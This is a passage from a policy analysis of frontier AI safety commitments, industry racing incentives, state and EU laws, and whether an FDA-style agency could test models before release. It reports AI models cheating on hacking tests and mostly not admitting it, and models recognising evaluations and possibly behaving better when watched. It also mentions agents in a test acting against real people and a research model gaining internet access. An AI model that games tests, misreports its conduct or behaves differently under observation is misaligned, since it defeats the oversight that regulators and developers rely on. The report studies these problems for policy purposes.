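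| Amodei's November plan | Agencies or licensed testers | An unacceptable risk to the public | The government | Covered, as is training |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Failing the tests, once they are compulsory | The body, under federal oversight | Not reviewed |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent assessors | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | Development can be suspended |
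| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing role; companies report incidents | A serious incident | Homeland Security | Only systems offered to others |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of getting those votes than a stricter bill because it already has Republican sponsors, although it may lose some of them over Trahan's changes on state law.

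## Do companies keep their safety commitments?

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so federal law still mostly lets frontier developers decide whether to keep their safety promises. The case for a regulator is stronger if they often break those promises.

### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded the wording of the promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, such as whether it defines the most risk it will accept. A framework gets 0 on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 25 if it addresses it partly, and 75 if it covers it well with minor gaps. A firm promise earns more than a statement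 that the company "may consider" something. The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by importance.

Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8 percent.

The researchers also calculated that a company that matched the best company on each of the 65 criteria would score 54 percent, three times the median. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, promises outside audits every year. Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and an OpenAI board committee can reverse management's decisions.

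Companies could make much better promises without inventing anything new. But a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a strict audit, and 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. Even the combined framework would have large gaps. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

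SaferAI chose a demanding standard, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. The scores also involve judgment, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780 of them. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The most important limitation is that a company can ignore a well-written framework, or be careful in practice despite a badly written one. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that the researchers graded.

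The study includes one simple test of whether companies keep their word, which is whether they published the frameworks they had promised. Six companies, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, had not.

### What companies did after promising the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments that companies first made in July 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report faults. Two researchers separately checked what each of the 16 signatories had published about itself by the end of 2024, and gave a point wherever this showed that the company had done what it promised. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

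The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, while Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, earned 13 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 earned no points. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the higher figure can't be right. The 16 companies could earn a total of 48 points across three questions. Only five earned any, and none earned more than two, so the total was at most 10 points, or 20.8 percent.

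A zero means the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway.

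### The AI Safety Index

A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Five companies also answered a survey. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed.

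The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. They also found that some companies treated whistleblowers worse than their policies promised. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. OpenAI told the institute that its outside testing had finished only after broad use by its staff.

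Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a result depends on one person's priorities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Two indicators also reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence development until scientists agree it is safe, but a company could reasonably refuse both and still test its models well.

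Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework, since Meta published one while releasing open models.

| Company | Wording of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, A = 4 (Future of Life Institute) |
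|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 2.28 |
| Google | 20% | 77% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column, but the columns are less independent than they look. The institute's reviewers graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and all the researchers relied heavily on what companies publish, so a careful company that published little would score badly in all three columns.

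### OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power

Following one promise over time can reveal more than an average score. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to lead work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date" to that work over four years.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

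The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They disagreed about when the problems started. Most said the shortage worsened after the board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the beginning. All of them agreed that there was a shortage, and Leike's public account supports them.

OpenAI's promise was so vague that it is harder to say whether the company broke it. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. Suppose OpenAI had 25,000 chips in July 2023. At 20 percent a year, the team would use 5,000 chips for four years, or 20,000 chip-years. At 5 percent, it would use 1,250 chips, or 5,000 chip-years. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the computing power in the last year.

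OpenAI could still claim to be keeping its promise of computing power, because the four years end in July 2027 and it had said that it expected many teams to contribute. Nobody outside the company could check. The promise would also be easier to keep now, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the company has far more today. But the team that was supposed to lead the work didn't get what its members had expected, and some of its more ambitious ideas stalled as a result.

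### Missing reports and quiet changes

Developers usually publish a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations, when they release a model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, although its framework committed it to sharing its test results. A draft of that framework also included capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. xAI left these thresholds out of the final version in August, according to Stelling and colleagues.

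Google was late to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It opened an experimental version of the model to the public in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. The company considered the "experimental" label a reason to wait, but people were already using the model.

xAI's February 2025 draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give outsiders unredacted documents. Google DeepMind's framework once gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the September 2025 version compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no number. It also lets the company take competitors' risks into account when it decides whether to release a model.

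Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Some may have corrected mistakes, and a company can keep following a strict rule internally after deleting it from a public document. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company learned something or just wanted more freedom.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic explained its most important change at length. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied the promise to pause to a series of AI Safety Levels, with stronger protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

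According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let the company lower its protections if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to tell the US government how dangerous the situation was and press it to act.

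Anthropic removed the promise to pause on 24 February 2026. It also stopped promising to reach, on its own, security that could keep state-backed hackers from stealing its models, and instead recommended that level of security for the whole industry. It kept the protections it already had.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old promise had started to make safety work worse, because a target that nobody can reach doesn't help engineers decide what to do next. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build defences against governments in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

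The promise also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to underestimate danger and to look for arguments that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would stop the company's work. Karnofsky thought they would describe the risks more honestly if crossing a threshold did not automatically trigger a pause.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic had strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought stopping on such evidence would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire staff. He added that the policy's designers had never mainly aimed for a voluntary pause, and that he wished the original policy had sounded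 less like an unconditional promise.

Critics called this a broken promise. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy tied the company's hands, and that people had chosen jobs because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the protections as it learned more, but not to remove the consequence of failing to have them. Critics also argued that a company that can delete a promise when it becomes inconvenient hasn't committed itself. Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change a great deal, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

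The footnote supports Karnofsky on one point, because it shows that the promise was never unconditional. But Anthropic deleted the promise instead of using the exception, which would have required a public warning. It did so when it expected the thresholds to matter soon. The new Risk Reports partly replace that warning, since they must disclose when Anthropic justifies a risk by citing competitors' behaviour.

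GovAI's analysis gives the personal views of its two authors, who were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But they already thought Anthropic probably wouldn't pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also argued that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. Dario Amodei's proposals since June go some way towards meeting this criticism.

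The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic also did what its framework required when it strengthened its protections in May 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the other developers that added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. The companies reported these measures themselves, but they acted without proof of danger, as if-then commitments are meant to require.

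Karnofsky's account shows why a written promise can matter inside a company. To stop users from tricking Claude into helping with weapons, Anthropic needed a good filter, engineers to build it into the product and keep it cheap to run, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked. Companies that sold access to Claude had to run the same filter. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without the policy, though he helped carry it out and is not a neutral witness.

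OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It did so without any agreement that other companies would stop too, which shows that a company may pause on its own.

The pause lasted only 11 days, though, and OpenAI knew what it had to fix. Anthropic's old policy might have required a pause of years while its engineers worked on defences that nobody knew how to build. Companies have mostly kept promises that required money, staff time or a short delay, but they have changed promises that could have put them far behind their competitors, as Anthropic did.

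### Why two careful companies might both race

Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better by not holding back.

Alder, the imaginary developer of Heron, has a competitor called Birch. Each can pause until its next model is safe or race ahead. Together they can earn $10 billion, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it earns $9 billion and the other earns $1 billion. Each company that races also creates expected losses of $3 billion for itself and $3 billion for the other, for example because an accident could turn the public against AI.

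If both pause, each gets $5 billion. If only Alder races, it gets 9 − 3 = $6 billion and Birch gets 1 − 3 = −$2 billion. If both race, each gets 5 − 6 = −$1 billion.

| Results in billions of dollars (Alder, Birch) | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| Alder races | 6, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder earns $6 billion by racing but only $5 billion by pausing. If Birch races, Alder loses $1 billion by racing but $2 billion by pausing. Birch is in the same position, so both race and lose $1 billion each, although each could have earned $5 billion if both had paused.

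Alder gains $1 billion by racing whatever Birch does. More generally, if each company that races causes a loss of $*h* billion to each company, including itself, Alder gains $(4 − *h*) billion by racing. It will pause by itself only if *h* is more than 4. Because *h* includes only losses to the companies, an accident that also cost the public $500 billion would not change Alder's calculation.

An unconditional promise by Alder to pause doesn't help, because Birch can then earn $6 billion by racing. A promise to pause only as long as Birch does might help, because Birch then has to choose between earning $5 billion by pausing and losing $1 billion by racing, so it will pause. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision to make its promises depend on what competitors do. But it works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic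 to know how well its competitors protect their models.

Each company may also wait for the others to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this support depends on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can check. None of the companies has promised to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

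Karnofsky doubts that the example fits the real industry, because some competitors would see Anthropic's pause as an opportunity. Suppose Birch thinks racing is harmless, so that *h* is zero. It then expects $5 billion whether both companies pause or both race, so it has no reason to want an agreement, and only an outside penalty would make it stop. To change a company's choice, a fine must be more than $(4 − *h*) billion. That threshold is $1 billion for a company that sees the danger and $4 billion for one that doesn't.

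### When a law enforces the framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers internal deployment, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the example, Alder gains $1,000 million by racing, so this fine would not change its decision. A fine might still embarrass a company or give its safety staff an argument in internal disputes.

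The wording of the framework then matters a great deal. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could hold a company to a firm promise of outside testing, but could do little with a statement that the company "may" allow such testing. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

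SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law did not prevent the change. It lets a developer change its framework if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That requirement would help with unexplained changes like those at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic also uses a separate framework to meet its legal duties, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

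New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria, so an almost empty document would not qualify. They also promise to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They still set much of the standard for "acceptable" themselves, but an official can question it.

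The EU can also impose much larger fines, up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, that is $1.2 billion, enough to make Alder pause if it expected to get caught. If Alder thought it had only a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $600 million, and it would race. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how companies respond.

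### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Companies that agree with each other to pause AI development may break US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that limit what customers can buy. A joint pause would keep better products off the market. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

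The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Several leaders can each say they would like the industry to slow down without having agreed to do it, and the companies kept releasing models that autumn. But the suit could make companies' lawyers nervous about the detailed talks a joint pause would need, including talks about who would stop, for how long and how the others could check.

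Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would help companies that sincerely wanted to be careful, but it could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to compete less. If a law required every developer to pause at the same threshold, they would not need an agreement with each other.

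## Could an agency judge a model's safety before release?

If a law made every developer stop at the same threshold, someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough to continue. The FDA makes the equivalent decision about drugs largely from clinical trials. An AI agency could copy this approach only if its tests revealed about as much about a model as trials reveal about a drug.

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell, two researchers at Harvard, listed the conditions that make drug approval possible and checked whether frontier AI meets them. They took no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks.

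### What drug approval depends on

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A molecule, the same in every pill | Anyone who fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools can change its risks |
| Companies the regulator can find | One sponsor submits the application | The developers are well known, but many other firms adapt their models |
| Harms with known odds | Doctors know what liver damage looks like and can estimate how often a drug causes it | Nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone their odds |
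| Testing that outsiders can see | The FDA knows about each trial, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part | Developers run many tests privately and choose what to publish |
| Development that outsiders can see | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell, partly because insurers won't pay for them | A developer can train and use a model without announcing it |
| Harm that mostly stays with the user | The patient bears most of the risk | A model can harm people in other countries who never used it |

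Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacle is probably that the odds of harm are unknown. When a drug strains the liver, doctors can measure the damage and estimate how many patients will need a transplant. An AI regulator may be able to name a possible disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, but not say how likely it is. The economist Frank Knight described this kind of uncertainty in 1921. The regulator may also miss a disaster nobody has thought of.

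Testers tend to look for dangers they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave with the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crisis, but their scenarios did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of banning a model merely because a regulator can imagine it ending the world.

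Their other main worry is enforcement, which is difficult even for the FDA. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no government watches AI developers nearly as closely.

Safety review before release may give frontier AI developers a stronger reason to behave well than it gives drug companies. A drug company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, so it has a reason to behave well with the regulator that will judge its next application. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so they would need the agency's trust even more often.

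### Zero Energy as a clinical trial

The best recent example of a government test comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The models started without a login, on a computer that could reach the network. They had to get the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the part of the network that held the company's research. AISI had planted a route for attackers in an earlier, easier network, but not in Zero Energy.

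GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

In a drug trial, researchers decide beforehand which result they will measure, called the endpoint. Ideally it is something patients care about, such as survival, but in some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, such as the growth of a tumour. AISI's endpoint was also a surrogate, for the damage real attackers would do with the model. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the real outcome, and Makena's did not. Researchers can gradually check whether a surrogate for hacking predicts real damage, since real attacks happen all the time, but they can't do the same for an engineered epidemic that has never happened.

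AISI's test used GPT-5.6 Sol as the comparison group. Its failures show that the task was hard and that the newer models are better at it, but not how much they would add to what a criminal can already do. A closer counterpart to a placebo trial would give the model to one group of human hackers and compare them with a similar group working without it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Such trials are possible, but Anthropic's large trial on weapons did not settle how high the risk was.

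Just as a drug trial enrols patients who resemble the people who will take the drug, a hacking test needs targets that resemble the organisations criminals will attack. Zero Energy is an unusual target because it is a small network with no real users and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. The FDA can respond to a narrow trial by approving the drug only for patients like those in it, but an AI agency can't restrict attackers to the kinds of network it has tested.

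The closest equivalent to a drug's dose is the amount of computing the model may use, which testers count in tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, and the model was still improving at that limit. A drug's label gives a dose and a doctor controls the prescription, but an attacker can keep paying for more attempts. Mythos Preview completed AISI's easier simulation, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 10 has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10).

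The FDA also assumes that the drug on sale is the one in the trial. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. It also became the first model to solve a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five, far above the FDA's 2.5 percent threshold. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, since the earlier version had failed to solve it. AISI concluded that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release.

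### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

Several conditions in the Zero Energy test affected the result, and they did not all push it in the same direction:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking | Easier than for a member of the public using the models |
| No human defenders watched the network | Easier than attacking a company with a good security team |
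| Some Windows protections were off, and the software had no patches from September 2026 or later | Easier than attacking a fully updated network |
| A router error let the models reach internal systems directly | Easier than AISI had intended |
| No human guided the models, and better tools or a bigger budget might have helped them | Harder than for a skilled, well-funded attacker |

AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is a reasonable view of what the models can do with better tools and more money, but less so of their chances against a well-defended company, since the router error gave them a head start and nobody was trying to stop them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into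 any hardened organisation.

Even so, 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a dangerous ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78 percent, the model would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time.

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to interpret. Sol may lack the ability, or it may have needed a larger budget, better tools or a few more attempts. A few runs could therefore give an agency good evidence for refusing a model, but the agency would rarely have equally good evidence that a model was harmless. If developers had to prove their models safe, as drug makers must for the FDA, the agency might have to refuse nearly every frontier model.

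In practice an agency would probably ask whether the safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy doesn't show whether they are, because AISI had switched the safeguards off. The agency would need a second set of tests in which skilled people try to get past the safeguards, and even those would cover only the methods the testers tried.

Tests also go out of date. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the first two models it tried solved it. OpenAI had already released both. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then improved faster than that. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, those abilities would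 more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes tell a test from real use, for example because the situation looks artificial, and it may then behave differently. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. A drug can't detect that it is being tested, although patients' expectations could affect a trial's result, so patients often don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

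Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, recognised nearly all of the company's traditional tests as tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 real uses, but recognises 95 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at its usual rate in the other 5 percent, testers will see about one failure in every 20,000 tests and conclude that the model is 20 times safer than it is. Running a hundred times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still understate the failure rate by a factor of 20. The usual statistics on rare failures assume that the tests resemble real use, and testers cannot tell from the results alone when this assumption is false.

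A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. To check whether it does, an agency could compare the model's behaviour in obvious and realistic tests, or compare test results with records from real use. With the company's data, it could also replay real conversations, as OpenAI does. Researchers could examine the calculations inside the model, but when Carpenter and Ezell wrote, it was still an open question whether this would reveal much about how large models behave.

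Models can also cheat. In July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked (*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and so can training data that happened to include the answers. A model that holds back because it recognises a test looks less capable or better behaved than it is. A regulator could not tell from the final score alone which of these had affected the result, so it would need full records of each run and people with time to read them.

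Safety tests can do harm, as drug trials can. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people.

### Updates, open weights and internal use

Approval at release works best when the product doesn't change afterward, the company can recall it, and it does little harm before it goes on sale. Frontier models often meet none of these conditions.

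An update can make an approved model more dangerous, as the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint suggests. Updates also make it harder to learn from what happens after approval. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If a developer changes its model every few weeks and customers add their own tools and instructions, an agency may not know whether a report about one version applies to others. Carpenter and Ezell add that customers who build products on a model often know too little about it to test it thoroughly, although their choices affect how risky it is.

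Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer releases them openly, so the agency has only one chance to judge the model. Users can remove the safeguards, so testing the model without them comes close to testing what an attacker would have.

A national agency also has little control over weights that a foreign company publishes. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. But it thinks open models may reach abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

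If so, a veto over closed American models would delay the spread of these abilities by perhaps a year. That could still be valuable, because the National Cyber Security Centre wants British organisations to patch flaws within hours, disconnect systems that don't need the internet and monitor their networks continuously, and many of them will need months to get ready.

Approval at release offers the least protection against models that a developer uses internally. A failed drug usually sits on a shelf and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but someone can steal an unreleased model, or its developer can use it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs, for some later changes to a model, or even for running the data centres.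 *Certified Safe* would require permission before training, but the agency would then have to decide before there was a model to test.

An agency would also have to know that the model exists. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that the company renting out the computers could probably detect it. Training methods that need less computing power would make detection harder. AISI currently relies on companies to give it access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without giving the institute access first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A few weeks later AISI was testing the latest models again, including one of Google's, under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

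### What would make approval workable

Carpenter and Ezell think approval could still work despite these problems if researchers found reliable early signs of catastrophic risk and agreed on standard tests for them. Regulators would also need a workable definition of a new model, a manageable number of developers, and a way to see what those developers were building and testing. Countries would have to agree on minimum rules. Such agreement matters more for AI than for drugs because harm from AI can cross borders so easily.

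A government could start with lighter rules and learn from them, as the United States did with drugs. The FDA's powers grew partly because scientists found better ways to test medicines. Regulators could first require AI developers to register their models and report test results and accidents. They would learn from the reports which dangers occur in practice and which tests predict them.

The history of drug regulation gives some reason to hope that other countries could learn to adopt stricter rules too, despite fears that companies would move to wherever the rules are weakest. Europe used to accept weaker evidence for drugs than the United States did, but it later moved towards the stricter American standard.

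The main objection is that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to learn from them. Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may make ineffective rules permanent, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm. Giving an agency the power to replace its tests without a new law could reduce the danger of making ineffective rules permanent.

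Since 2024, testing has become easier to observe because some developers now have to publish safety frameworks and a few let outside evaluators work inside the company. Government testers can also measure some dangerous abilities much better. But models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good results less convincing.

### How the FDA might test generative AI

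The FDA has started working on a smaller version of this problem. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Whether that is strictly true depends on what counts as using generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, cites a product the FDA cleared in December 2025 in which a language model talks to the patient but decisions follow fixed rules.

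Most AI-enabled medical devices reached the market because their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. An AI agency could similarly save time by comparing each new model with the last approved one. But if the agency allowed each model to be slightly more dangerous than the one before, the tenth might be far more dangerous than the first without having had a full review.

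On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a different method in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper does not change any rules and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to use the methods it describes. The FDA normally tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but a generative device may have too many of both for that to be practical, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

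The agency therefore looked at how medicine judges doctors. Examiners cannot test students on every patient they will meet, so students take exams and practise under supervision, and doctors face further checks during their careers.

Suppose a chatbot tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital. The FDA would first place it on a grid with two axes. One is how independently the device acts, from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting under supervision or entirely by itself. The other is how much harm a wrong answer could do. The chatbot only gives advice, but that advice could lead people to a fatal decision, so it would rank as high-risk. Advice on using a mild skin cream for poison ivy would rank low. Adding a line that tells patients to talk to their doctor would not lower the chatbot's risk ranking.

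The chatbot would then take a kind of exam. The FDA lists ten areas to choose from, including medical knowledge, calculating doses correctly, and giving consistent answers when a patient rewords a question. Sending too few people to hospital, or sending everyone, would count against the chatbot. Testers would also try to trick it into discussing subjects outside its purpose. The company would have to set the pass marks beforehand, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA is cautious about public tests, partly because the answers may have been in the model's training data.

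Next comes the equivalent of supervised practice, in one or more of five forms, from the least to the most demanding:

1. The device answers questions from old patient records.
2. The device runs alongside staff in a real clinic, but nobody acts on its answers.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. Researchers run a new clinical study, which could be a randomised trial.

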